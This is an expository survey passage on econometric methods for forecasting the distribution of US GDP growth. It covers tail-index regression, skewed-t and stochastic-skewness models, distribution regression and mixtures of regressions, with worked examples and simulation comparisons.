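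For a skewed-t, the ratio of expected shortfall to the quantile at the same level approaches ν/(ν − 1) as the level goes to zero. If ν is constant, the shortfall far in the tail is therefore a fixed multiple of the quantile and adds no information about how risk changes with the predictors. The approximation is poor at the 5 percent level, though. If the 5 percent quantile is 0.6 percent growth and ν is 4, the approximation gives a shortfall of 0.8 percent, which is impossible because expected shortfall can't exceed the quantile.

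The contradiction also requires linear quantiles all the way to level zero, but the two-step procedure estimates lines only at its four levels. A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by assuming that those four quantiles are linear and letting the others curve. The proof does rule out treating the skewed-t forecasts as an extension of a linear quantile model into the tails.

### A regression for tail thickness

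Adrian, Sasaki and Wang replace the skewed-t tail with a Pareto tail, in which the probability of an outcome beyond a given distance falls as a power of that distance. The power ν(x) = exp(x′β) depends on the predictors x and is always positive. They estimate the two tails separately.

For the lower tail, let m be the sample median of growth and c a threshold, such as the 10 percent quantile of all observed growth rates. The tail-index regression uses only the outcomes below c and picks the β that minimises

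Σ [ ν(xₜ) × log( (Yₜ − m)/(c − m) ) − log ν(xₜ) ]

Outcomes far below the threshold have large logs, so the regression lowers ν at the predictor values where they occur. A separate kernel estimate, which gives more weight to quarters with similar predictors, supplies F(c | x), the probability of falling below the threshold. The tail quantiles and the shortfall are then

Q(τ | x) = m + (c − m) × ( τ / F(c | x) )^(−1/ν(x))

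SF(τ | x) = m + ( Q(τ | x) − m ) × ν(x)/(ν(x) − 1)

Measuring distances from the median avoids the impossible shortfall in the example above. The next table uses a median of 2.5 and a threshold of −1.

| Chance of growth below −1 | ν | 5% quantile | Expected shortfall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| 40% | 4 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| 40% | 3 | −4.5 | −8.0 |

Financial stress can thus worsen the outlook by making a bad year more likely or by making bad years more extreme. Separating the two effects requires many observations, but with 172 quarters, a 10 percent threshold leaves only 17 to estimate the three coefficients of ν(x).

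The method covers only the tails. To get a full density, Adrian, Sasaki and Wang suggest joining the Pareto tails to another estimate of the middle, such as interpolated quantile regressions, and rescaling the result so that total probability equals one. They leave this to future work.

### The simulations

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang simulated data from skewed-t distributions whose four parameters, including ν, vary with current growth and financial conditions. They calibrated the distributions to the US data behind *Vulnerable Growth* and compared both methods at levels 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.99, using 2,500 samples for each design.

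The new method's average forecasts were close to the true quantiles at both horizons. The two-step forecasts were too low in the lower tail for year-ahead growth. With 500 observations, their interquartile range did not contain the true value at any of the five lower levels. One quarter ahead, the two-step estimates in the upper tail became extremely variable at level 0.99. The methods differed less on expected shortfall, where their bias was similar one quarter ahead but the two-step method had about twice the downward bias one year ahead.

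The conflict over ν probably explains little of this gap. When Adrian, Sasaki and Wang removed the conflict by holding ν constant in another set of simulations, the two-step method improved only slightly. A more likely cause is that the scale of the simulated distributions is an exponential function of the predictors, so the true quantiles are curved and the linear regressions are wrong before any extrapolation. The errors at level 0.05 fit this explanation, because the skewed-t normally passes through the regression estimate at that level.

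The new method also performed better when the true ν(x) had squared terms that its formula omits. But all the forecasts are for average values of the predictors, where the kernel estimate has the most data, so the simulations do not cover forecasts made under severe financial stress.

### The 488 quarters

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang also forecast US growth one year ahead for every quarter from 1895 to 2016, using current growth and a financial stress index built from historical newspapers. Each forecast uses only earlier data. About 49 of the 488 outcomes should fall outside the range between the 5 and 95 percent quantiles. The actual count was 27 with the two-step method and 48 with the new method.

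The two-step ranges were too wide on average. They were about as wide after 1945 as before, although growth became much steadier, and after 1970 growth almost never fell outside them. The new method's ranges narrowed after 1945.

The count is weaker evidence for the new method than it seems. If the 488 outcomes were independent, 27 would be 3.3 standard deviations below the expected number. But year-ahead forecasts made in consecutive quarters overlap, and if only one in four carries independent information, the shortfall is about 1.6 standard deviations. The count also tests levels 0.05 and 0.95, the edges of the original grid, so it doesn't show which method extrapolates better beyond them.

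The largest differences appear in crises. The first two rows below set current growth at its historical median and use the full sample.

| Forecast of year-ahead growth | Two-step method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile, median financial stress | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| 5% quantile, stress as in 2008Q4 | −10.2 | −4.6 |
| 5% to 95% range, made in 1929Q4 | −6.4 to 6.8 | −2.5 to 0.9 |

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang consider −10.2 implausible because the lowest growth rate in their data is −7.2 percent. They also object that the two-step method widens the range in both directions during a crisis, when the danger is on the downside. Their objection is convincing for the upper end but harder to judge for the lower end, because the official US accounts show real GDP falling by about 8.5 percent in 1930 and almost 13 percent in 1932. By those figures, the 1930 outcome was below both lower bounds, and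 the new method's bound was further off.

### Similar shortfalls from different tails

On modern US data, the choice of tail seems to matter much less. Mitchell and colleagues computed the 5 percent expected shortfall and longrise for 1973 to 2015 with the skewed-t and with the interpolated grid, which has normal tails. The estimates were nearly the same at both horizons, though those from the skewed-t were somewhat more volatile. In both, downside risk varied far more than upside risk, as in the original finding.

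The two methods agree partly because both start from the same 5 percent regression, so every swing in that quantile passes into both shortfalls. The comparison is also in-sample, and the skewed-t densities come from the original code, which cuts them off at −15 and 10. In the two-peaked economy, this cutoff changes the fitted skewed-t's 5 percent shortfall from about −10 to −5.5. Without the cutoff, the two methods may therefore agree less on US growth in quarters when the fitted tails are very fat.

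## Direct estimation with a parametric family or with thresholds

A forecaster can also skip the quantile regressions and estimate a skewed-t distribution directly from the observed growth rates. Its location, scale and asymmetry vary with the predictors or with past growth, and the forecaster chooses the coefficients that maximise the likelihood. The log-likelihood is the sum over all quarters of the log of the model's density at the observed growth rate, so these coefficients also maximise the average in-sample log score.

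### A skewed-t with moving parameters

Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella, in *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, apply this approach to US GDP growth. Their skewed-t differs from the one that Azzalini and Capitanio proposed. It joins two halves of a Student's t at the peak μ and gives them different widths. If ε is growth minus μ, the log density is

log f = log C(ν) − log σ − ((ν + 1)/2) × log( 1 + ε²/(νs²) )

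where s = σ(1 + ϱ) above the peak and s = σ(1 − ϱ) below it, and C(ν) is a constant that depends only on ν. The asymmetry ϱ lies between −1 and 1, and the probability of growth below the peak is (1 − ϱ)/2. The table shows what a change in ϱ does when μ = 2, σ = 2 and ν = 5.

| | ϱ = 0 | ϱ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 5% quantile | −2.0 | −3.8 |
| 95% quantile | 6.0 | 4.4 |
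| Chance of growth below 2 | 50% | 65% |

A shift in asymmetry lowers expected growth by more than a percentage point without changing the most likely growth rate. Delle Monache and colleagues estimate that most of the movement in expected US growth since 1973 came from the asymmetry parameter ϱ, while the location parameter μ stayed fairly stable.

After each quarter, the model updates μ, log σ and a transformed ϱ by a rule of the form

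new value = b × old value + a × s + c′x

x contains the financial predictors, and s is the slope of that quarter's log density with respect to the parameter, scaled to have a variance of about one. If a lower μ would have given the observed growth rate a higher density, s is negative and μ falls. The next table gives s for two outcomes under the symmetric density above.

| Growth that occurred | s for location | s for scale | s for asymmetry |
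|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| −18 | −0.7 | 4.2 | −3.8 |

Growth of −18 lowers the location by less than growth of −1 does, because under a fat-tailed distribution an extreme outcome is weak evidence about the centre. The effects on scale and asymmetry are larger but level off as outcomes worsen, at 4.5 and −4 in this example. This limit helps keep the estimates stable through the pandemic quarters.

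Each of the three parameters is the sum of a permanent part, which drifts slowly, and a temporary part, which fades and responds to the predictors. The permanent parts can absorb lasting changes, such as the decline in growth volatility after the mid-1980s. The tail parameter ν is constant over the whole sample, so it cannot jump between quarters as it does when a forecaster fits a new curve every quarter.

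The rule determines the next quarter's parameters exactly from the data up to the current quarter, so the likelihood has a simple formula. Delle Monache and colleagues estimate the model by Bayesian simulation, with priors that pull the coefficients on the predictors towards zero.

### How the model forecast US growth

Delle Monache and colleagues used data from 1973 to 2020. Their predictors are two lags of four components of the NFCI, which measure risk, credit, leverage, and the debt of households and non-financial firms. They re-estimated the model every quarter from 1980 and forecast growth one quarter and one year ahead. They used the GDP figures available at the time of each forecast, but the latest version of the NFCI, because real-time versions exist only from 2013.

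The table compares the direct model's forecasts with those from the two-step procedure of Adrian and colleagues. The first three rows are ratios, and values below 1 favour the direct model. In the last row, a positive value favours it.

| Measure | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the point forecast | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| CRPS | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Quantile score weighted towards the lower tail | 1.01 | 1.03 |
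| Gain in log score | 2.47 | 0.57 |

Over the whole period, the differences in CRPS and in the lower tail are small and statistically insignificant. From 2000 onwards, the direct model's CRPS is 8 percent lower one quarter ahead and 10 percent lower one year ahead, and both differences are significant.

The result is very different under the log score. A gain of 2.47 means that, on a geometric average, the direct model's density at the outcome was about 12 times as high. The 84 forecasts from 2000 onwards account for 93 percent of the total gain over the 164 quarters, and the average gain in and around recessions was 8.6. Gaps this large arise when one density is almost zero at the outcome. The pandemic quarters are likely examples, since growth was about −30 percent at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2020. Delle Monache and colleagues report that their results are robust to excluding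 2020, so the pandemic is probably not the whole explanation. A few quarters still seem to account for much of the log score gain, so the CRPS is a better guide to the difference in an ordinary quarter.

The direct model was also better calibrated. Delle Monache and colleagues converted each PIT to a normal scale, on which the values from a well-calibrated forecast have mean 0 and variance 1. At the one-year horizon, the variance was 2.07 for the two-step procedure and 1.29 for the direct model. A variance above 1 means that outcomes fell in the tails of the forecast densities too often, so the two-step densities were too narrow, although the paper describes them as too dispersed.

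The direct model's CRPS was lower than that of a normal model with time-varying volatility, by 5 percent at one quarter and 12 percent at one year. Only part of this improvement came from the financial predictors. A version without them had only a slightly higher CRPS at one quarter, and its gain in log score over the normal model was 0.12, compared with 0.06 for the version with predictors.

The early forecasts also depend heavily on the priors. The first forecast uses only 28 quarters of data, and the model has 24 coefficients on the predictors alone, eight in each of three equations.

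### Volatility and asymmetry with their own shocks

Stochastic-volatility models let volatility change through random shocks of its own, in addition to whatever past data imply. Iseringhausen (2021), in *A time-varying skewness model for Growth-at-Risk*, extends this idea to asymmetry:

growth = μₜ + exp(hₜ/2) × εₜ

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + shock

δₜ = φδₜ₋₁ + xₜ′β + shock

The log volatility h follows a random walk, and δ sets the asymmetry of ε, which equals √λ × (z + δ) minus the mean of that product. Here z is standard normal and λ is a random positive multiplier. If δ is negative, z + δ is usually negative, so a large λ usually moves the draw further left. With 10 degrees of freedom and δ = −1, the skewness is −0.40.

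Because h and δ are unobserved, the likelihood has no simple formula, and Iseringhausen simulates both along with the coefficients. The model uses the same β for all 11 advanced economies in the data, which run from 1973 to 2019. This gives about 2,000 quarterly observations to estimate the effect of financial conditions on asymmetry, although many countries share the same recessions. Tighter conditions raised downside risk in the near term, but the relationship reversed at longer horizons. On average, the model forecast downside risk better than quantile regression, mainly up to two quarters ahead, and upside risk better up to four quarters ahead.

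A similar model for the United States had a smaller advantage over the two-step procedure. In *Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models* (2023), its log scores and CRPS are as good or better, and its estimate of downside risk during the financial crisis is about the same.

Other researchers estimate the time-varying parameters from multiple data series. Labonne (2025), in *Asymmetric uncertainty*, estimates common factors for location, scale and shape from a large set of monthly US indicators, then uses them to estimate current-quarter growth before the official figure appears. Lhuissier (2025), in *Assessing Asymmetric Macroeconomic Risk*, models several US series with a shared factor whose skewness varies over time. The model's density forecasts were more accurate than those of single-series benchmarks, especially in downturns,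 and the estimated skewness varied over time even when the model included no financial variables.

### One curve, one peak

Direct estimation removes quantile crossing, the choice of levels and the separate matching step, and every observation helps determine the tails.

The family can still be wrong. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For the economy with a recession peak at −2 and an expansion peak at 3, the best-fitting split distribution with normal tails has its peak at 3.8, with a scale of 3.2 on the left and 0.7 on the right.

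| | True distribution | Best direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% quantile | −3.6 | −4.1 |
| 5% quantile | −2.7 | −2.1 |
| Chance of growth between −1 and 1 | 5% | 20% |

The direct fit's 1 percent quantile is close to the truth, whereas the skewed-t matched to four quantiles put it at about −11. The matched curve only has to pass through the four points, but the direct fit maximizes the likelihood, which falls when a fat tail assigns probability to growth rates that never occur. The direct fit has only one peak, however, so it misses the trough between recession and expansion. Its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.17, compared with 0.32 for the best normal. Removing the rest of the error requires a family that allows more than one peak, such as a mixture.

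Researchers also disagree about whether quarterly growth data contain enough information to estimate a changing asymmetry at all.

### One logit for each threshold

Distribution regression avoids choosing a family. Despite the similar name, it is not a density regression, because it estimates a separate model for each of many thresholds. For a threshold y, the forecaster records whether each quarter's growth was at or below y and fits a logit or probit to these yes-or-no outcomes. The logit version is

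F(y | x) = Λ( α(y) + x′β(y) ), with Λ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

Foresi and Peracchi proposed the method in 1995 to study stock returns, using a fixed number of thresholds. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, extended it to a continuum of thresholds so that it describes the whole conditional distribution.

Suppose the threshold is zero growth, and the only predictor records whether financial conditions are tight. In an invented sample, growth was zero or lower in 13 of 130 normal quarters and in 16 of 40 tight ones. Let D be 1 in those 29 quarters and 0 in the others. The logit chooses α and β to maximise

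Σ [ D log p + (1 − D) log(1 − p) ]

where p is the fitted probability for each quarter. The solution is α = log(13/117) = −2.20 and β = log(16/24) + 2.20 = 1.79. The fitted probability is 10 percent in normal quarters and 40 percent in tight ones, the same as the observed shares. If the quarters were independent, the standard error of the second figure would be about 8 points.

With a yes-or-no predictor, the fitted probabilities never decrease as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold has at least as many outcomes below it. Koenker, Leorato and Peracchi show in *Distributional vs. Quantile Regression* (2013) that distribution regression and quantile regression give identical estimates of the conditional distribution in this case.

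This guarantee no longer holds when the predictor takes many values. Suppose x is an index of financial conditions, and the logits give a probability of Λ(−3 + 1.2x) that growth is at or below −1 and Λ(−2 + 0.8x) that it is at or below 0.

| x | Chance of growth at or below −1 | Chance of growth at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 59.9% |

At x = 3, the implied chance of growth between −1 and 0 is −4.7 percent. This negative probability is the threshold version of quantile crossing, and sorting also repairs it. Wied (2024), who applied distribution regression to German incomes, discusses another repair, isotonic regression, which replaces values that are out of order with their average. Both probabilities would then be 62.2 percent. Either repair gives a valid distribution function, but isotonic regression assigns zero probability to growth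 between −1 and 0 when x = 3.

Distribution regression also has trouble in the tails. If growth fell below −5 in only three quarters, and all three had tighter conditions than any other quarter, the logit's likelihood would keep rising as its slope grew, so the fitted probability would jump from 0 to 1 at some value of the index. Below the lowest threshold, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the tail, as with a quantile grid.

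Each logit can have its own coefficients, so the estimated density can have several peaks. The method also gives the probability of negative growth directly. But a fine set of thresholds makes the density noisy, as a fine quantile grid does.

### Thresholds compared with quantiles

Koenker and colleagues compared the two grids in a design where both models are correct and the outcome is a linear function of one predictor plus a logistic error. The table gives the mean squared error of the quantile estimated by distribution regression, divided by that of quantile regression, in samples of 100. Values above 1 favour quantile regression. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor explains.

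| R² | 10% quantile, predictor at its lower quartile | 10% quantile, predictor at its median | 50% quantile, predictor at its median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.43 | 4.25 | 4.30 |

The advantage of quantile regression over distribution regression grows with R² because most observations add little information to a logit when the predictor is strong. An observation with probability p of falling below the threshold counts in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.01 at p = 0.01. A strong predictor makes most observations almost certain to fall on one side of any given threshold, so they get little weight. Quantile regression at level τ gives every observation the same weight, τ(1 − τ). That weight is small at extreme levels, which is why distribution regression can do better there.

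In large samples, the two methods compare the same way whether the forecaster wants quantiles or probabilities, because for both methods the size of the quantile error is the size of the probability error divided by the density.

Regressions that predict GDP growth usually have a low R², so the first row of the table is the most relevant. At R² = 0.1, the ratios lie between 0.83 and 1.13 for all the quantiles and predictor values in the experiment. Efficiency therefore gives little reason to prefer either method for growth forecasts.

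Quantile regression loses some of its advantage when the spread of the errors varies. In another experiment, the errors were 63 percent more spread out in one group than in the other. With the predictor at its median, the ratio was 0.58 for the 10 percent quantile and 0.38 for the 30 percent quantile. But the binary regressions included a term for the changing spread in its correct form, which a forecaster would not normally know. Leorato and Peracchi (2015), in *Comparing Distribution and Quantile Regression*, extend the comparison to sorted estimates and several kinds of misspecified model.

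The *Supplement to "Inference on Counterfactual Distributions"* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly, 2013) reports simulations based on US wages, with eight predictors, 500 logits and 500 quantile regressions. Sorting lowered the error of distribution regression by 14 percent with 100 observations, by 3 percent with 1,000 and by almost nothing with 10,000. The next table shows the ratio of the sorted estimates' root mean squared error to that of quantile regression.

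| Observations | Continuous wages | A third of wages rounded to the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.28 | 0.70 |

With continuous wages, quantile regression was more accurate at every sample size. When wages are rounded, the true quantiles jump, so a straight line no longer fits them, but the logit for any single threshold remains correct. In large samples, the error from this poor fit exceeds quantile regression's advantage in estimation error. When the spread of wages also depended on the predictors, the logits were wrong too, and quantile regression estimated the conditional distribution more accurately even with rounding.

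Statistical agencies publish GDP growth to one decimal place, so rounding matters little for growth forecasts. It matters more for policy interest rates, which central banks usually change in steps of a quarter point.

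## Direct estimation with a mixture of regressions

The best one-peaked curve for the recession-and-expansion economy misses the trough between the two peaks, however long the sample. A mixture of regressions can reproduce the trough because its density is a weighted sum of several normal densities:

f(y | x) = Σ w_c(x) × (1/σ_c) × φ( (y − x′β_c)/σ_c ), summed over components c = 1 to C

Here φ is the standard normal density and x includes a constant. Each component c has its own regression line x′β_c and standard deviation σ_c. The weights w_c(x) are positive, add up to one and change with the predictors. A change in x can move the peaks through the regression lines or shift probability between peaks through the weights.

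### Calm and stress

In an invented economy, growth comes from one of two normal distributions, calm with mean 3 or stress with mean −4, both with standard deviation 1.5. The predictor x is an index of financial conditions, and the log-odds of stress are −3 + 1.5x. The weight on the stress distribution is therefore Λ(−3 + 1.5x), where Λ is the logistic function used in the threshold logits.

| x | Weight on stress | Chance of negative growth | Mean growth | 25% quantile |
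|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 34% | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 51% | −0.5 | −4.0 |

Almost all stress outcomes and 2.3 percent of calm outcomes are negative. At x = 2, the mean growth rate of −0.5 is the least likely value between the two peaks.

As x rises, the 25 percent quantile falls slowly and then drops. At x = 1, stress accounts for 18 percent of outcomes, and the remaining 7 points of the 25 percent come from the lower end of the calm distribution, which puts the quantile at 0.9. At x = 1.5, stress accounts for 32 percent, so the quantile is the stress distribution's own 78 percent quantile (0.25/0.32 = 0.78), which is −2.8. The drop is steepest near x = 1.27, where the weight on stress passes 25 percent. The 10 percent quantile drops near x = 0.54 and the median at x = 2.

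No straight line follows such a path. Suppose x is 0 in 60 percent of quarters, 1 in 30 percent and 2 in 10 percent. With unlimited data, quantile regression at level 0.25 finds this line:

| x | True 25% quantile | Fitted line | Actual chance of growth below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 19% |
| 2 | −4.0 | −3.2 | 35% |

Adding levels to the grid does not help, because the new levels only fill the gaps between quantiles that are already wrong. Even with unlimited data and a quantile regression at every level between 0 and 1, the lines would imply an 8 percent chance of negative growth at x = 0, 30 percent at x = 1 and 37 percent at x = 2. The true chances are 7, 20 and 51 percent.

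The threshold logits would do much better in this economy because the true log-odds of negative growth are close to linear in x. They are −2.6, −1.4 and 0.0 at its three values.

At x = 2 the grid understates the chance of negative growth by 14 percentage points, all of it approximation error. The mixture has no approximation error here because its formula is correct, but the forecaster must estimate its weights. Of 170 quarters, about 23 would be stress quarters. Even if the forecaster knew which ones, the estimated chance of negative growth at x = 2 would have a standard error of about 10 points. With 60 quarters instead of 170, the standard error would be about 17 points, and the mixture's advantage could easily disappear.

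### What depends on the predictors

Mixtures of regressions differ in which of their parts depend on the predictors. *Bayesian dependent mixture models* (Wade, Inácio and Petrone, 2023) classifies the many Bayesian versions by this choice. Some model the outcome and the predictors jointly, some fix the weights and let the components vary with the predictors, and some let the weights vary. Fixed weights would fail in the calm-and-stress economy, where the components stay the same and only the weights change.

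Economists took up moving weights through *Smoothly Mixing Regressions*, a 2005 working paper by Geweke and Keane that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 2007. In their model, each component has a score equal to a linear function of the predictors plus normal noise, and the observation belongs to the component with the highest score. They try five versions, from a linear regression whose errors follow a fixed mixture to a model in which the weights and every regression line depend on the predictors. In another version, only the weights depend on the predictors, as in the calm-and-stress economy, and they report an example of it in a decade of S&P 500 returns.

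They also argue that quantile regression wastes information in finite samples because it ignores the order of the quantiles. They find their model an attractive alternative for modeling men's earnings by age and education, a standard application of quantile regression.

Villani, Kohn and Giordani (2009), in *Regression density estimation using smooth adaptive Gaussian mixtures*, also let the variance of each component change with the predictors. If each component has a constant variance, the mixture can forecast more volatile growth in bad times only by moving weight between components. In their simulations, such a mixture had difficulty with data whose variance changes, and its forecasts deteriorated quickly as the number of predictors grew. Letting the variances change also reduces the number of components needed. Li, Villani and Kohn, in *Modeling Conditional Densities Using Finite Smooth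 Mixtures*, also address the problem of overly simple components. Villani, Kohn and Giordani add that many economic problems do not need the full model. In their example with US stock returns, a single flexible component may be enough.

Norets (2010) shows that finite mixtures of normal regressions, with weights that vary smoothly with the covariates, can approximate large classes of conditional densities in KL divergence.

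### A chain of yes-or-no logits

One logit can set the weights of two components. For more than two, Rigon and Durante use a chain of logits in *Tractable Bayesian density regression via logit stick-breaking priors* (2017; journal version 2021). Schröder adapts their model to forecast US inflation.

The first logit gives the probability ν₁(x) that a quarter belongs to component 1. If it does not, the second logit gives the probability ν₂(x) that it belongs to component 2, and so on. The last component takes whatever remains. The weights are

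w_c(x) = ν_c(x) × (1 − ν₁(x)) × … × (1 − ν_{c−1}(x)), with ν_c(x) = Λ(x′ψ_c)

Statisticians call this stick-breaking, because each logit breaks off a share of what is left of a stick of length one.

Suppose the calm-and-stress economy had a third, sluggish component. The first logit still gives the probability of stress, and a second logit with log-odds −2 + x gives the probability of sluggish growth when there is no stress.

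| x | First logit | Second logit | Stress | Sluggish | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 12% | 5% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 82% | 73% | 82% | 13% | 5% |

The weight on sluggish growth rises and then falls, although both logits only rise. With a few components, the chain can produce weights that no single logit could.

Schröder gives every component its own regression on the same predictors and compares the result to a regime-switching model in which the regimes and the switching probabilities depend on the data. Unlike in a Markov-switching model, the probabilities do not depend directly on last quarter's regime, so any persistence has to come through the predictors, which include past inflation.

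### Estimation by sampling

Nobody observes which component produced a given quarter, so the estimation has to infer it. Rigon and Durante's sampler repeats three steps many times.

In the first step, it assigns each quarter to a component at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights and on how well each component explains the outcome. In the calm-and-stress economy, suppose growth was −1. The density at −1 is 0.036 under stress and 0.0076 under calm. If x was 1.5, the weights are 0.32 and 0.68, and the probability that this was a stress quarter is

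0.32 × 0.036 / (0.32 × 0.036 + 0.68 × 0.0076) = 0.69

If x was 0, the same growth rate would have a stress probability of only 0.19.

In the second step, the sampler updates the chain of logits. The first logit uses all quarters and models whether each is in component 1. The second uses only the quarters outside component 1 and models whether each is in component 2. A logit has no simple posterior formula, so Rigon and Durante draw a hidden variable ω for each quarter from a Pólya-Gamma distribution. Given ω, the logit becomes a linear regression of (z − ½)/ω on the predictors, where z is 1 if the quarter is in that logit's component and 0 if not. Bayesian quantile regression uses a hidden exponential variable for the same purpose.

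In the third step, the sampler runs an ordinary Bayesian regression on the quarters in each component to update its line and its variance.

For the full-sample results in the 2024 version of the paper, Schröder discarded the sampler's first 100,000 draws, took another 1,000,000, and kept every hundredth because consecutive draws can be strongly correlated.

### The variational shortcut

A variational approximation replaces sampling with optimisation. The forecaster considers only distributions in which groups of parameters are independent of one another, and finds the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Rigon and Durante update each group in turn and repeat until the solution stops changing. The result may be only a local optimum, so they start from several initial values.

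They compared the methods on 2,312 pregnancies, modelling the length of gestation given the concentration of a by-product of the pesticide DDT in the mother's blood. Sampling took about five minutes on a laptop, and the variational method took 6.6 seconds. The estimated probabilities of early delivery were very similar, but the variational method tended to over-smooth some peaks of the conditional density. This is a drawback for a forecaster who chose a mixture to see extra peaks.

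In the 2024 version, Schröder used sampling for the full sample and the variational method for forecasting, and found that the two methods gave very similar inflation densities. The 2025 version uses the variational method throughout.

The variational method also avoids label switching, because it settles on one labelling. In a two-component model, swapping the names of the components and reversing the sign of the log-odds leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a sampler can swap the labels partway through. If it labels the stress component "1" in half the draws and the calm component "1" in the other half, the average mean of component 1 is −0.5, which describes neither. Villani and colleagues point out that label switching is harmless for the forecast density, because the sum over components does not depend on their names. It matters only for interpreting the components.

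### Priors and small components

A five-component model with two predictors has 32 parameters: five regression lines with three coefficients each, five variances, and four logits with three coefficients each. For US growth, there would be 172 quarters of data to estimate them. Schröder's inflation model has ten predictors, counting past inflation, which gives at least 104 parameters with a constant. Its earliest forecasts use only about 100 quarters. Without shrinkage, the estimates would be too imprecise to be useful.

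Schröder puts a horseshoe prior on the coefficients of the logits, separately for each component, so the prior has the most influence on logits that few quarters inform. In the calm-and-stress economy, if the forecaster knew which of the 170 quarters were stressed, the slope of 1.5 would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the prior would barely change it. A weaker slope could shrink almost to zero. The weight on stress would then stay near its average of 13 percent, even at x = 2, where the true weight is 50 percent.

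Each coefficient in the regression lines has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior has more effect on components with fewer quarters. Suppose the stress component has eight quarters, with average growth of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the component has only a constant, the prior pulls the estimated mean to −3.1. With 80 quarters, the estimate would be −3.9. The effect also depends on the units. Rigon and Durante standardise both the outcome and the predictor, which would make the same prior much weaker in terms of growth. Schröder describes standardising only the predictors.

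Another drawback at horizons beyond one quarter is that the model treats outcomes as independent given the predictors, although the errors of multi-quarter forecasts overlap and are correlated. Schröder acknowledges that this can lead to misspecification and leaves open whether the variational method handles it better than sampling.

### How many components

Rigon and Durante's model has infinitely many components in principle, but in practice they use five, as does Schröder. Both rely on the chain of logits to drop unneeded components, since later logits matter little once the earlier ones have assigned nearly every quarter to a component.

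Rigon and Durante justify the cut-off by bounding the distance between the finite and the infinite model, measured by the total absolute difference between the densities that the two models assign to the whole sample. The bound is

4 Σ (1 − E[ν(x)])^(C − 1), summed over the observations

Under a prior centred at zero, E[ν(x)] is one half. With 170 quarters and five components, the bound is 4 × 170/16 = 42.5, which guarantees nothing because the distance between two densities can never exceed 2. The bound falls below 0.1 only with 14 or more components. Five components may well be enough for macroeconomic data, but showing this requires evidence on fit.

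Villani and colleagues choose the number of components by cross-validation, keeping the model with the highest log density for held-out data. They prefer this to the marginal likelihood, the usual Bayesian criterion, because it is less sensitive to the prior. Schröder suggests that anyone who wants to choose can do so more quickly by estimating the model with one component, then two, and so on, and keeping the version with the highest value of the criterion that the variational method maximises. This criterion approximates the marginal likelihood.

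Schröder also simulated data from known mixtures and allowed the model up to five components. The table shows the share of samples in which it used the right number.

| True shape | Components | T = 50 | T = 200 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 19% | 55% | 77% |
| Two peaks far apart | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three peaks | 3 | 81% | 99% | 94% |
| Two peaks, skewed | 2 | 73% | 89% | 95% |
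| Outliers | 2 | 67% | 36% | 29% |
| High kurtosis | 2 | 24% | 15% | 10% |

The model finds well-separated components reliably, even with 50 observations. At the sample sizes common in macroeconomics, it does much worse on the normal distribution, often using two components when one is enough. For the last two shapes, its accuracy falls as the sample grows, usually because it uses one component too many. An extra component does not necessarily add a peak, and it does little harm to the density forecast. But forecasters should not interpret the number of components as the number of regimes in the economy.

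### Schröder's simulations

The November 2025 version of *Mixing it up* compares density regression with the interpolated grid on eight known shapes, using 500 simulated samples of each size from 50 to 500 observations. Schröder estimated both methods variationally. The table gives the average KL divergence from the true density for the smallest and largest samples.

| True shape | Density regression, T = 50 | Grid, T = 50 | Density regression, T = 500 | Grid, T = 500 |
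|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Negative skew | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Positive skew, fat tails | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two peaks far apart | 0.87 | 2.25 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Three peaks | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Two peaks, skewed | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Outliers | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| High kurtosis | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The two methods perform about equally on most shapes, and with 500 observations they differ by at most 0.02 on seven of the eight. The exception is the shape with two very narrow peaks far apart, which linear interpolation handles badly. Density regression is also poor on this shape with 50 observations, but it improves quickly, to 0.30 with 100 observations and 0.08 with 200. The grid barely improves after 200.

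The grid does slightly better on the three-peaked shape at every sample size. This is surprising, because the true density is a mixture of three normals, the form that density regression assumes. Estimating the eight parameters of such a mixture from 500 observations should give a KL divergence of about 0.01, but density regression's reported loss is 0.10. A wrong number of components cannot explain this, since the fitted model had three in 94 percent of these samples. Over-smoothing by the variational method is a possible cause. It would also be consistent with the grid's loss of 0.08 on this shape, which is higher than the 0.03 that Mitchell and colleagues reported with 1,000 observations.

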